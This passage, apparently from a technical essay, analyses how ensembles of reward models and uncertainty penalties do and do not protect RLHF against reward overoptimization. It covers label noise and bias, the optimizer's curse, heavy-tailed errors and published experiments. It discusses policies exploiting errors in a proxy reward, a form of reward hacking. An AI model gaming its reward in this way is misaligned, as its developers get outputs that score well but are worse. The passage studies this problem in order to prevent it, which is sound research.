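Flips also make learning slower. In the error bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove for their corrected training method, they appear as a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 2 at a flip rate of 25%. Because the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, it takes four times as many to make up for this factor. The correction itself is simple if the flip rate is known. With $L$ for the loss on the recorded choice and $L'$ for the loss on the reversed one, the corrected loss is

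$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L - \varepsilon\,L'}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

which equals the noise-free loss on average.

Label bias, by contrast, can reverse which answer labelers prefer. Suppose a hesitant correct answer is 1 point better than a confident wrong one, so that unbiased labelers choose it 73% of the time. If biased labelers add 2 points for confidence, the wrong answer is 1 point ahead, and they choose the correct one only 27% of the time. Knowing the overall rate of mistakes would not be enough to restore the right order, because the mistakes favor confident answers.

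How often labelers agree doesn't show whether their errors come from noise or bias. Coste and colleagues cite typical agreement rates of 60–75%, and they reverse 25% of their labels to imitate that level of disagreement. But in the example just given, two labelers agree 61% of the time whether they mostly choose the right answer or, because of bias, the wrong one.

### What each kind of ensemble can detect

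Ensemble members trained on biased labels share the error from that bias, and members trained on the same dataset can also share its chance errors. If longer answers win 55 of 100 comparisons by luck, as in the earlier example, the best-fitting scores put them $\log(55/45) = 0.20$ points ahead, although the true difference is 0.

Five simple reward models trained to the best fit on these 100 comparisons will all give longer answers an extra 0.20 points, whatever their random seeds. They all share the same chance error, so their disagreement is zero. If each model instead has its own 100 comparisons, the five estimates scatter around the true value of 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.20, and their average is typically off by about 0.09. However, this requires 500 comparisons, and one model trained on all 500 would be about as accurate as that average.

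The bootstrap is a cheaper option. Each member trains on a random sample of the original comparisons, with some drawn more than once and others left out. The estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.20, which is a correct guide to how large the chance error might be. But the estimates are centered on 0.20 instead of 0, so averaging them doesn't remove the error.

Coste and colleagues trained every member on all the data because training on less of it made the members less accurate. Every member therefore learned from the same wrong labels, the 25% that had been reversed. Real reward models are less predictable than the simple ones above, so different seeds may still lead them to learn different things from those labels. The resulting disagreement does not show what the members would have learned from a different set of labels.

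Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, works out a case in which the effect of the seed has an exact formula. The members are linear models with more weights than training examples. They start from random weights with standard deviation $\alpha$ and train until they fit the data perfectly. The variance of their predictions for a new input $x$ is then

$$\alpha^2 \lVert P x \rVert^2,$$

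where $Px$ is the part of $x$ that lies outside every combination of the training inputs. Young confirmed this with ensembles of 256 models, each with 60 weights and 20 training examples, where the typical error of the formula was 1.9%.

The training labels do not appear in this formula. Reversing every label or adding a bonus for confidence would change all the members' predictions together and leave their disagreement unchanged. For inputs that the training data fully cover, $Px$ is zero and so is the disagreement, even if all the labels are wrong. Disagreement appears only when an input has some feature that the data do not cover, which supports the idea that a penalty works mainly on unfamiliar responses. Large language models are not linear, so for reward models the formula is only an illustration.

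Young uses it to argue that disagreement reflects training choices and not real uncertainty, because doubling $\alpha$ quadruples the disagreement without changing what anyone knows. The scale is arbitrary, but under the standard Bayesian assumption in the paper, the correct variance is also proportional to $\lVert Px \rVert^2$, so ranking the inputs by disagreement would still order them correctly from least to most uncertain. The developer has to tune the weight $\lambda$ anyway, and can correct for the difference in scale by doing so.

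The table shows which sources of error can cause disagreement in four kinds of ensemble. Every ensemble also varies the training seed. In the last kind, each member has its own set of comparisons from a different group of labelers.

| Source of error | Seeds differ | Resampled data | Pretraining differs | Labelers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Draw of labels | No | Partly | No | Yes |
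| Pretraining | No | No | Mostly | No |
| Model class | No | No | Only if the designs differ | No |
| Labelers' habits | No | No | No | Only where the groups' habits differ |

In pretraining, a language model learns from large amounts of text before it becomes a reward model. Ensemble members that share pretraining start with the same representation of which answers are similar, so they tend to generalize from one answer to the same others. Members pretrained separately may still share some errors, because separate runs tend to use similar text. Members can also share a model class, which is the set of functions that a given design can represent. If every member reads only the first 2,000 words of a response, the rest cannot affect any member's score and so cannot cause disagreement.

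The same reasoning applies outside language models. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a particle physics paper on networks that predict the amplitudes of particle collisions, finds that averaging an ensemble does not reduce the error from noise in the shared training data or remove the bias from networks that are too simple.

### A test against a known truth

Nobody knows the true quality of every response that a real reward model scores, so it is hard to measure how much error an ensemble misses. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, therefore used an artificial problem with a known answer. They argue that the usual methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are incomplete because they leave out bias and capture only part of the variance.

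In the experiment, an ensemble of 10 networks learned a curve from the same noisy points, with a different seed for each network. Each network predicted both the height of the curve and the amount of noise. On the left, the curve bends sharply and the points have almost no noise. On the right, the curve is smooth and the noise is strong. A good estimate would show high epistemic uncertainty on the left, where the curve is hard to learn.

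The networks missed the sharp bends on the left, but they all missed them in much the same way, so their disagreement there was low. Their estimates of the noise, meanwhile, were far too high. If $f(x)$ is the true curve and $\hat f(x)$ the prediction, the expected noise estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2(x)] = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x) - \hat f(x)\big)^2,$$

so the networks' own error appears as randomness in the data. A reward model can fail in a similar way. If it misses the feature that separates a good answer from a bad one, it gives them nearly equal scores, as it would if labelers had no clear preference.

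Jiménez and colleagues also measured the full variance by drawing 20 fresh datasets and training 10 networks on each. With 100 points per dataset, the predictions of these 200 networks had an average variance of 0.041. The variance within the ordinary ensemble was 0.007, about a sixth of that. The bootstrapped ensemble had a variance of 0.006, so bootstrapping did not help. With 500 points, the variances were 0.013 for the fresh datasets, 0.004 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.003 for the bootstrap.

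The ordinary ensemble's average bias was 0.147 with 100 points and 0.100 with 500. The paper compares these numbers directly with the variances, which are in squared units, and this makes the gap look larger than it is. The square root of 0.007 is about 0.08, so on a common scale the bias of 0.147 was a little under twice the disagreement, which is still a large gap. More data reduced the disagreement, so the predictions appeared more certain even though they were still systematically wrong in the difficult region.

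*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating ensembles of classifiers, discusses a related problem, that ensembles can mistake the limits of their model class for noise in the data, but points out that this problem disappears once the models are flexible enough. Jiménez and colleagues agree that flexible networks can in principle represent almost any curve. The bias in their demonstration arises because data is limited and developers deliberately keep networks from fitting every point.

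They advise checking for bias separately and treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. The advice on lower bounds suits the ordinary ensemble but not every method. In their results with 100 points, three of the eight methods gave a larger variance than the fresh datasets did, and one of these variances was about 100 times too large.

The experiment also leaves out label bias. Its labels scatter evenly around the true curve, so a flexible enough network with unlimited data would learn that curve. If the labels were biased, the same network would learn the labelers' bias, and agreement between networks would be even less informative than it was in the experiment.

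### Does bias count as epistemic uncertainty?

If epistemic uncertainty includes everything a developer doesn't know, disagreement is a poor measure of it because it misses label bias. Disagreement looks more accurate if the term covers only what more data would resolve, since that excludes label bias. Many papers use this narrower definition and call the remaining uncertainty aleatoric, meaning true randomness. Label bias fits neither category. Collecting more labels from the same people doesn't remove it, but it isn't random, and an exact check of the answers could remove it.

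Young shows with a small example that the two definitions don't cover every case. A hidden fact $J$ (not the number of members) is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. All the training data come from situation A, where the labels are coin flips unrelated to $J$. The task is to predict the label in situation B, where it always equals $J$. One label from situation B would be enough to do this, but no number of labels from situation A would help.

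Young therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds: aleatoric, reducible with more of the same data, and reducible only with data from a different source. Label bias fits most naturally in the third. Young's example isn't a perfect match, because its data are uninformative while biased labels are misleading, but the remedy in both cases is a different kind of evidence. Young adds that a single figure for epistemic uncertainty doesn't show whether more of the same data would be enough or different data are needed.

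In a noisier version of the example, the label in situation B matches $J$ 90% of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 on a scale where complete uncertainty between two outcomes is 0.693. In Young's experiments, ensembles of eight small networks trained on many simulated cases, half with each value of $J$. The best prediction in situation B was therefore 50%, and all the networks learned to give it as training continued. The ensemble's estimate of the epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.231 after brief training to 0.00035 after the longest training, even though nobody had learned anything about $J$. Reward models usually train on one fixed dataset, which is closer to the linear case above, so their disagreement need not fall in this way.

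Whether disagreement counts as epistemic uncertainty also depends on how the ensemble will be used. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) considers a developer who will deploy one member but doesn't know which is best. Disagreement then measures uncertainty about that choice. If the developer instead deploys the average of all the members, there is no such choice, and the same disagreement becomes part of the averaged model's total uncertainty.

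The broader definition, which counts better evidence as well as more evidence, is more useful here because a developer needs to know about any error that could mislead training. Label bias is epistemic uncertainty by that definition, but under either definition an ensemble whose members all learned the same bias cannot measure that bias, because it cancels when one member's score is subtracted from another's.

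## Regressional failures: selecting for noise in the reward

Ensemble members are less likely to share random scoring errors than any other kind, so an ensemble should help most with regressional failure. Much of the benefit comes from averaging the members' scores. An uncertainty penalty improves on the average only if some responses have noisier scores than others.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the regressional form the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, traces the term to Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper of the same name. Suppose an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate.

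The proof takes one line. Write $\mu_i$ for the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ for its estimate. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{i^*}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[V_b] \;=\; \mu_b \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mu_{i^*}].$$

The first step holds because the chosen option has the highest estimate, the second because the estimates are right on average, and the third because no option is worth more than the best one.

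The gap grows with the number of options. If all the options are worth 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85 with three options and around 2 with 30, according to the blog post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. With 1,000 options, as in a large best-of-n search, it is about 3.2.

The gap shrinks when the options' true values differ. With three options whose true values are 1 point apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At 2 points apart, the expected disappointment is 0.21, and the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which fixed a simulation error that had made the disappointments in the original paper too small (0.22 and 0.05).

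An overestimated score does not harm someone using a language model if the top-scoring response is still the best one available. The harm comes when errors in the scores put a worse response on top. A method that corrects the overestimate may still leave that response ranked first.

### Shrinkage when the noise is equal

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior, which is a distribution of the values one would expect before seeing any estimates. Suppose the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a score $s$ has a normal error with variance $v$. Bayes' rule then gives an expected quality of

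$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{s}{1+v}.$$

This is called shrinkage because it pulls every score towards the prior mean and pulls noisier scores further. A score of 3 with an error variance of 1 becomes 1.5. If the prior and the error variance are correct, the winner's adjusted score is right on average, even after selection.

If every response has the same error variance, shrinkage divides all the scores by the same number, and the same response wins. An uncertainty penalty that uses this variance subtracts the same amount from every score, so it doesn't change the winner either. To choose better, the developer has to reduce the errors themselves, and averaging several scores for each response does this when their errors are independent.

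The size of the improvement depends on $m_n$, the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 2.51 for $n = 100$. The winner of best-of-n sampling has an average score of $m_n\sqrt{1+v}$ and an average quality of $m_n/\sqrt{1+v}$. The table applies these formulas to the two ensembles from the earlier comparison of shared and member-specific error.

| Reward | Error variance | Winner's score | Winner's quality |
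|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.00 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| Average of five, no shared error | 0.20 | 2.75 | 2.29 |
| Average of five, mostly shared error | 0.92 | 3.47 | 1.81 |
| Error-free reward | 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 |

Using five reward models recovers about 70% of the quality lost by using a single model if their errors are independent, but about 5% if they share most of their error.

### When some scores are noisier than others

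Error variance usually differs between responses, for instance because the training comparisons cover some kinds of response better than others. Suppose poems are rare in the comparisons, and response A, a poem, scores 3 with an error variance of 4. Response B, a short factual answer, scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25. With the same standard normal prior, A's expected quality is 3/5 = 0.6 and B's is 2/1.25 = 1.6, so B should be chosen even though A scores higher.

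Subtracting half the error variance also ranks B first, with a reward of 2 − 0.125 = 1.875 against 3 − 2 = 1 for A. Any $\lambda$ above 0.27 gives the same ranking. In practice the developer observes the members' disagreement, not the error variance of their average. For five members with independent errors, the disagreement is on average four times that error variance, so a $\lambda$ one quarter as large gives the same average penalty.

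A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows how much unequal noise can matter. Ten boxes of gold coins are each labeled with an estimate of the number inside. The first label reads 50 and is exact. Each of the other nine labels is the true number plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. These labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box marked 60 looks best, but it and the other eight noisily labeled boxes each contain 45 coins, five fewer than the first box.

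Someone who knew only the labels and the dice could still have avoided the mistake. The nine noisy labels have a variance of about 71.5, and the dice alone would produce 66.5, so nearly all the variation is noise. Estimating the prior from the labels shrinks the 60 to about 49.4, just below the exact 50. Statisticians call such methods hierarchical, and the Columbia post notes that Smith and Winkler used one. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) present a recent version that they tested at Meta. They report less bias than existing methods, even when some modelling assumptions fail badly.

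Shrinkage and the penalty can disagree about responses that score below average. For example, one response might score −1 with an error variance of 4, and another −0.5 with an error variance of 0.25. Shrinkage gives −0.2 and −0.4, so the first response is probably better. The penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives −3 and −0.625, which reverses the order. Best-of-n sampling would rarely select either one. But reinforcement learning uses the reward of every response the policy produces, so the penalty can push the policy away from responses that are probably better.

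Unequal noise can cause overoptimization even when the labels are unbiased. Suppose 99% of responses have an error variance of 0.25 and the other 1% have an error variance of 25, while quality follows the same standard normal distribution in both groups. The higher a response's score, the more likely it is to belong to the noisy 1%.

| Score | Chance that the response is a noisy one | Average quality |
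|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.58 |
| 3 | 6% | 2.25 |
| 4 | 49% | 1.69 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.31 |

Selecting responses that score 5 instead of 3 lowers the average quality of the selected responses from 2.25 to 0.31. A penalty based on the true error variances would prevent this. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty reduces the reward of an ordinary response that scores 3 to 2.88, and that of a noisy response that scores 5 to −7.5.

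*AISC team report*, from a 2023 project, contains a similar simulation in which each option's error has its own randomly drawn standard deviation. The expected true value peaked at a moderate proxy value and fell towards the average of all the options at higher proxy values.

### Does Bayesian reasoning solve the regressional form?

The calculations above use the correct prior and the correct error variances, which a developer doesn't have. Abram Demski once claimed that Bayesian reasoning overcomes regressional failure, but he withdraws the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. He argues that a Bayesian expects no disappointment on average, but that this expectation is calculated from the Bayesian's own prior. If the prior is wrong, the disappointment can be systematic.

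For example, suppose the error variance is 1, and a developer assumes that quality also has a variance of 1 when it is really 0.25. The developer shrinks a score of 3 to 1.5, but responses that score 3 have an average quality of only 0.6. Wrong error variances are worse, because they can also change the ranking. If the developer believes that the poem's error variance is 0.25 instead of 4, its expected quality appears to be 2.4, and it again ranks above the factual answer.

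Demski argues that Bayesian updating on enough evidence is guaranteed to correct such mistakes only under further assumptions, typically that at least one of the hypotheses under consideration is true. He therefore prefers to demand calibration directly. A developer could check calibration by collecting fresh labels for high-scoring responses and comparing them with the scores. If the labels contain only random mistakes, this will show how much the scores exaggerate, but it will miss any bias that the new labels share with the old ones.

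One commenter on the post defends the Bayesian approach by defining the true goal as whatever a specified procedure would construct from people's preferences, which ensures that the goal is among the hypotheses. This works for an abstract definition of human values, but a reward model has no such guarantee, since its training data may not record the feature that makes a response good.

The other defence concerns Demski's worry that optimizing a mixture of hypotheses could sacrifice the true one if it has less than half the total weight. A commenter suggests that hypotheses with substantial weight will mostly agree because they all generalize from the same data, so it would be hard to satisfy many of them while completely failing the true one. This is only partly reassuring for reward-model ensembles, because members trained on the same data also share mistakes.

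*AISC team report* takes a position between these two. It argues that with ideal beliefs, choosing the option with the highest expected value is the best anyone can do, and regressional failure disappears. But real beliefs only approximate ideal ones, so maximizing expected value under them still optimizes a proxy. Adding uncertainty about the beliefs themselves only moves the problem up another level. The team still hopes that the first round of Bayesian reasoning reduces the gap, and this seems right for reward models, because a roughly correct estimate of which scores are noisy is better than treating them all alike.

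### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues show that stricter selection raises average quality without limit if quality has no upper limit, errors are independent of quality, and very large errors are rare enough, as with normally distributed errors. The collapse they describe under heavy-tailed errors happens because a very high score almost always comes from an enormous error.

A KL penalty fails to prevent this because it charges very little for making such responses slightly more common. Suppose the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^3$. Errors above 10,000 then have a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that raises this to one in a thousand gains at least 10 points of average score, and its KL divergence is only about

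$$0.001 \times \log 10^9 \approx 0.02.$$

If the chance of an error larger than $t$ is instead $e^{-t}$, the same change costs about 10, roughly 500 times as much. With the heavier tail, the policy could gain the same 10 points at a lower cost by favouring even larger errors.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model were approximately normal, but its scores for random sequences of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards, using a method designed for attacking language models. The highest-scoring sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was extremely improbable. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and an average score only about 0.02 higher. These are small,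 older models, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

An uncertainty penalty can contain heavy-tailed errors if the members don't share them. Suppose four of five members score a response correctly and the fifth overrates it by $x$. The mean rises by $x/5$ and the variance is $0.16x^2$, so the penalized reward changes by

$$\frac{x}{5} - 0.16\,\lambda x^2.$$

If four ensemble members rate a response accurately and the fifth overrates it by $x$, then with $\lambda = 0.5$ the penalized reward rises by at most 0.125, and it falls if $x$ exceeds 2.5. If all five members overrate the response by $x$, the variance is zero and the penalized reward rises by the full $x$.

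The favourable result for light tails has two limits. First, it only describes what happens as the score goes to infinity. In the earlier example with 1% noisy responses, the errors are independent of quality and have light tails, so average quality eventually rises again, but it doesn't get back to 2.25 until the score reaches about 59.

Second, the result requires errors that are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which quality follows a standard normal distribution, and only responses with a quality between −1 and 1 have errors, with a variance of 4. The score is right on average at every level of quality, but the very highest scores all belong to mediocre responses with large errors, and the average quality of the selected responses falls to 0. If each member had its own independent errors, disagreement would mark exactly these responses as suspect.

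Because the reward models they tested seem to have light tails, Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors related to quality explain the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues reported. If so, those declines had more to do with which responses the reward models misjudged than with the size of random errors.

### An experiment with deliberately noisy labels

The clearest evidence that ensembles help with noisy labels comes from Coste and colleagues, who compared the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty in 2023. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters. A gold model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the true reward and labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They trained the proxy reward models on these labels, either unchanged or with 25% reversed. Most of the results are for their standard ensemble of five reward models with 44 million parameters each.

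For best-of-n sampling, Coste and colleagues generated up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With clean labels, all three ways of combining the scores raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average result of optimizing one member alone. With noisy labels, the improvement was as much as 75%, though the paper's abstract gives 70%. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization in either case, but the mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy.

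The penalty did better than averaging, which suggests that some responses had much noisier scores than others and that the members disagreed about those responses. Averaging would have been enough if every response had equally noisy, independent errors.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the final gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which constrained the policy so much that its final gold score was considerably lower.

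Disagreement between members also grew during training when the policy optimized the mean. The variance almost tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with noisy ones, so training was moving towards responses that the members judged differently. With noisy labels, the variance penalty limited this growth to about 20%. The benefit persisted with reward models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and with different amounts of data. Adding a fourth member made a noticeable difference, but a fifth usually added little.

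These experiments do not test label bias, because the gold model's labels count as correct by definition and the random label reversals do not favour any kind of response. The results show only that ensembles can protect against noise, and perhaps against errors on unfamiliar responses.

It is less obvious why the ensembles helped even with noise, since all five members trained on the same reversed labels. The paper doesn't establish why, but a plausible explanation is that the members generalized differently from those labels.

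Suppose a label is reversed, so that a muddled recipe is marked as better than a clear one. A large network can fit that label in many ways. It might learn to give higher scores to recipes, to long sentences, or to some detail that appears in that one response. The random seed affects which of these the network learns. All five ensemble members would then be wrong about the original pair, but their errors on new responses would differ from member to member.

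The disagreement measurements fit this explanation, since the members disagreed much more from the start when the labels were noisy. But there are other possible explanations, such as noisy labels making training less stable. A direct test would give each member its own random reversals of the same clean labels. If this reduced the error of the average much further, it would show that the original members had still shared much of their error.

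### Errors in the variance estimate

With five members, as noted earlier, the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%. For $J$ members with independent, normal errors, the relative standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{J-1}},$$

so it would take 33 members to reduce it to 25%, and 201 to reduce it to 10%.

When all responses are equally noisy, this imprecision makes the penalty slightly harmful. Suppose five members have independent errors with variance 1, so their average has an error variance of 0.20. The true variance is the same for every response, but the measured disagreement varies by chance, and a penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ adds this variation to the score as noise. The penalized score has an error variance of 0.28, 40% higher than without the penalty.

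When some responses are noisier than others, optimization can exploit the variance estimates as well as the scores. About 1 in 57 noisy responses will have less than a tenth of the expected disagreement because all five errors happen to be similar. In the example where 1% of responses are noisy, a search through 12,500 responses will include about 125 noisy ones, and about two of those will have disagreement this low. Each of them would receive a penalty of at most 1.25 points instead of the usual 12.5 or so.

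Such a response also needs an inflated average score to win. When errors are normally distributed, the average of five errors is independent of their spread, so few responses will have both an inflated average and a small spread. The penalty therefore removes most of the overrated noisy responses. But the harder the developer optimizes, the more likely the search is to find one that all five ensemble members overrate by coincidence.

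Adding members quickly makes these coincidences rarer. With ten members, only about 1 in 2,700 noisy responses would have less than a tenth of its expected disagreement. A developer could also shrink the variance estimates towards the average for similar responses, as Smith and Winkler shrink the value estimates. A poem would then receive close to the usual penalty for poems, even when its five scores happen to agree.

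### Using variance to limit how far the policy moves

Instead of subtracting the variance from the reward, a developer can use it to set the strength of the KL penalty for each response. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, train the policy on

$$r(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\sigma^2(x,y)$ is the estimated variance of the score. The policy can move freely towards responses with reliable scores, while moving towards uncertain ones is expensive. This resembles shrinkage more than the subtractive penalty does, because a very uncertain response tends to stay near its original probability.

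The paper's formula for the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/(\beta\sigma^2)}$, where $\beta$ sets the overall strength of the constraint. The result depends on where the zero of the reward scale lies. The poem, with a score of 3 and a variance of 4, has a ratio $r/\sigma^2$ of 0.75, and the factual answer has a ratio of 8. If all scores were 3 points lower, the ratios would be 0 and −4, and the poem would have the higher one. This happens because the derivation divides the reward by the variance inside the average, which changes the objective. Solving for the original objective gives an exponent of $(r-\mu)/(\beta\sigma^2) - 1$, where $\mu$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, so adding the same number to every score has no effect.

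Banerjee and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, using the variance never increases the risk of ending up with a policy worse than the starting one. In an example with three possible responses, it cut this risk from 39% to 0.15%. The proof treats the variances as known and assumes that errors are normal, independent between responses and average zero, which rules out label bias. If all the variances are equal, the proof's formulas give the same risk with and without the method. In the experiments, the benefits were also smaller when the variances differed less between responses.

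In their ensemble test, they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using ten reward models, and treated a larger reward model as the true reward. They trained 80 policies with the method and 80 without it. The average true reward was 0.34 with the method and 0.31 without, a difference that could easily be chance. But with the method, results varied much less between runs, and the share of policies that did worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%. In six further tests, where other language models supplied a range of scores for each response, the average reward was again about the same and the risk was lower. Those tests used the midpoint of the range as the true reward, so the errors averaged zero by construction.

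Part of the lower risk may come from a stronger KL penalty overall. In the published algorithm, the KL term has a weight of 1 under the ordinary method and a weight equal to the variance under the new one. In Banerjee and colleagues' benchmark measurements, the ensemble's variances were typically above 3. Weights that large would hold the policy closer to its starting point even if the variances did not track which scores were unreliable. A comparison with an ordinary KL penalty of the same average strength would separate this effect from that of penalizing unreliable scores more heavily.

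The ensemble's members also shared everything but their final layer. Banerjee and colleagues trained one reward model, froze the rest of it, and then trained ten final scoring layers in parallel for half a pass through the data. The ten scores still differed considerably, even for a correct answer to who created Superman. Some of that disagreement may be left over from the layers' random starting weights, because they were trained so briefly. And if the shared features represent a confident tone as a sign of quality, all ten scores can carry the same error.

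## Extremal failures: responses far from the training data

Extremal failure begins when training produces responses unlike any that labelers compared. An uncertainty penalty should help here, because the reward models in an ensemble often disagree more about responses far from their training data. But they disagree mainly about features that the data never covered. When a policy exaggerates a feature that the data did cover, such as length, the models can all be wrong in the same way.

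### Underspecification

Many reward models can fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose every correct answer in the training data is also polite, and every wrong answer is curt. One model might learn to score correctness and another to score politeness, and both would do perfectly on new data of the same kind. They would differ only on a polite wrong answer or a curt correct one. Researchers call this underspecification. Training determines how a model behaves on data like its training data, but leaves its behaviour elsewhere partly to chance.

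If some members of an ensemble reward politeness and others reward correctness, their scores for a polite wrong answer will differ, and the penalty will lower that answer's reward. But the members won't necessarily disagree. Politeness may be easier for a network to detect, in which case all five members could learn to reward it.

### How far the penalty lets a policy go

Let $t$ measure how far responses have moved in some new direction, such as the number of worked examples beyond the usual range. Each member's score rises along a straight line with its own slope. If the slopes have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the scores at distance $t$ have mean $tm$ and standard deviation $ts$. With a variance penalty, the reward is

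$$R(t) = tm - \lambda t^2 s^2, \qquad \text{which peaks at} \qquad t = \frac{m}{2\lambda s^2}.$$

When $m = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, two members with slopes of 0.5 and 1.5 give $s = 0.5$, and the reward peaks at $t = 4$. Slopes of 0.95 and 1.05 give $s = 0.05$, and the reward peaks at $t = 400$.

The penalty contains no information about where true quality starts to fall. Suppose quality follows the curve used earlier for model insufficiency, $t - 0.1t^2$, which peaks at $t = 5$.

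| Spread of slopes, $s$ | Penalized reward peaks at | True quality there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 0.3 | 11 | −1.2 |
| 0.2 | 25 | −37.5 |
| 0.05 | 400 | −15,600 |

In the first row, the policy stops close to the best possible point, partly by luck. In the last row, it might never reach 400, but the penalty would not be the reason.

Raising $\lambda$ to 40 would move the peak in the last row to $t = 5$, but the same $\lambda$ applies to every other direction. Where the slopes have a spread of 0.5, the reward would then peak at $t = 0.05$, so the policy could hardly move, even towards better answers.

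Subtracting the standard deviation instead of the variance gives a reward of $t(m - \lambda s)$, which is linear in $t$ and keeps rising if $m$ exceeds $\lambda s$. With $\lambda = 1$, the reward falls only if the spread of the slopes exceeds their mean. For two members, this requires one of them to score the new feature negatively. If both score it positively, this penalty slows the policy but never reverses its direction.

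More data of the same kind can make the failure worse. If each member trains on its own draw of comparisons, $s^2$ is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons therefore move the peak ten times further out, while true quality still peaks at $t = 5$. The extra data makes the members agree more closely on the slope, but that slope holds only within the range of the data.

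Ensemble members that differ only in their seeds may not disagree at all. If the data contain answers with up to three worked examples, an answer with thirty only has more of a familiar feature, and Young's formula for linear models gives zero disagreement. A feature that never varied in the data, such as rhyme, would produce disagreement immediately. This suggests that a response can be far from the training data either because it has a new feature or because it takes a familiar one to an extreme, and that an ensemble handles the first case better.

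### Do reward models come apart?

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues measured underspecification using 25 reward models for each combination of task and model size. The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without factual errors. At each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), they pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each version five times per task, again changing only the seed.

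The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data similar to their training data. The 3-billion-parameter models for Reddit summaries agreed with labelers 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

The next test was best-of-n sampling. One model picked the best of 64 summaries of a post, and the other models scored the winner. The winner beat an average summary by 2.21 points when scored by the model that picked it, 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 points when scored by models with different pretraining. Two models with different pretraining picked the same winner 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two models that shared pretraining.

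Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these gaps to distribution shift, in which selection moves responses away from the training data, but their figures suggest that ordinary regressional failure explains most of the gap. In the example above, the gain measured by models with different pretraining was 76% of the gain measured by the picker. The share was also 76% with only two summaries to choose from. If two models' scores are jointly normal, this share should stay constant however many samples there are, because the picker always selects partly for its own noise. If the models had diverged as summaries became more extreme, the share would have fallen. At other sizes, and on the assistant task, it fell by only about 2 to 3 points over the whole range.

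Reinforcement learning provides better evidence because it can move a policy much further from where it started. At intervals during training on Reddit summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues drew five summaries per post and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lowest between reward models with different pretraining. Some of the decline may have occurred because a policy's five summaries could become more alike during training and therefore harder to rank. But the variance that Coste and colleagues measured also rose during training, which similar summaries would not explain. Disagreement therefore seems to grow as optimization moves a policy away from its starting point.

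### Does disagreement point to the errors?

For a penalty to work, the ensemble's disagreement has to grow and also be larger on the responses that the ensemble gets wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested the second condition in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* and found only a weak relationship between disagreement and error.

Gleave and Irving fine-tuned every member of their ensembles from one pretrained model. Members differed in the starting weights of the final layer, and each trained on its own random half of the comparisons. As ground truth, they used the predictions of a separate reward model trained on all the human comparisons of Reddit summaries, and they trained the ensemble on labels drawn from those predictions. For each pair of summaries, they compared the ensemble's error with the variance of its members' predicted probabilities.

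The rank correlation between error and disagreement ranged from 0.25 with three members to at most 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving translate the higher figure into 13% of the variance explained. If the relationship is roughly normal, then of two pairs, the one with more disagreement would also have the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gleave and Irving speculate that ensembles of thousands of models might be good enough.

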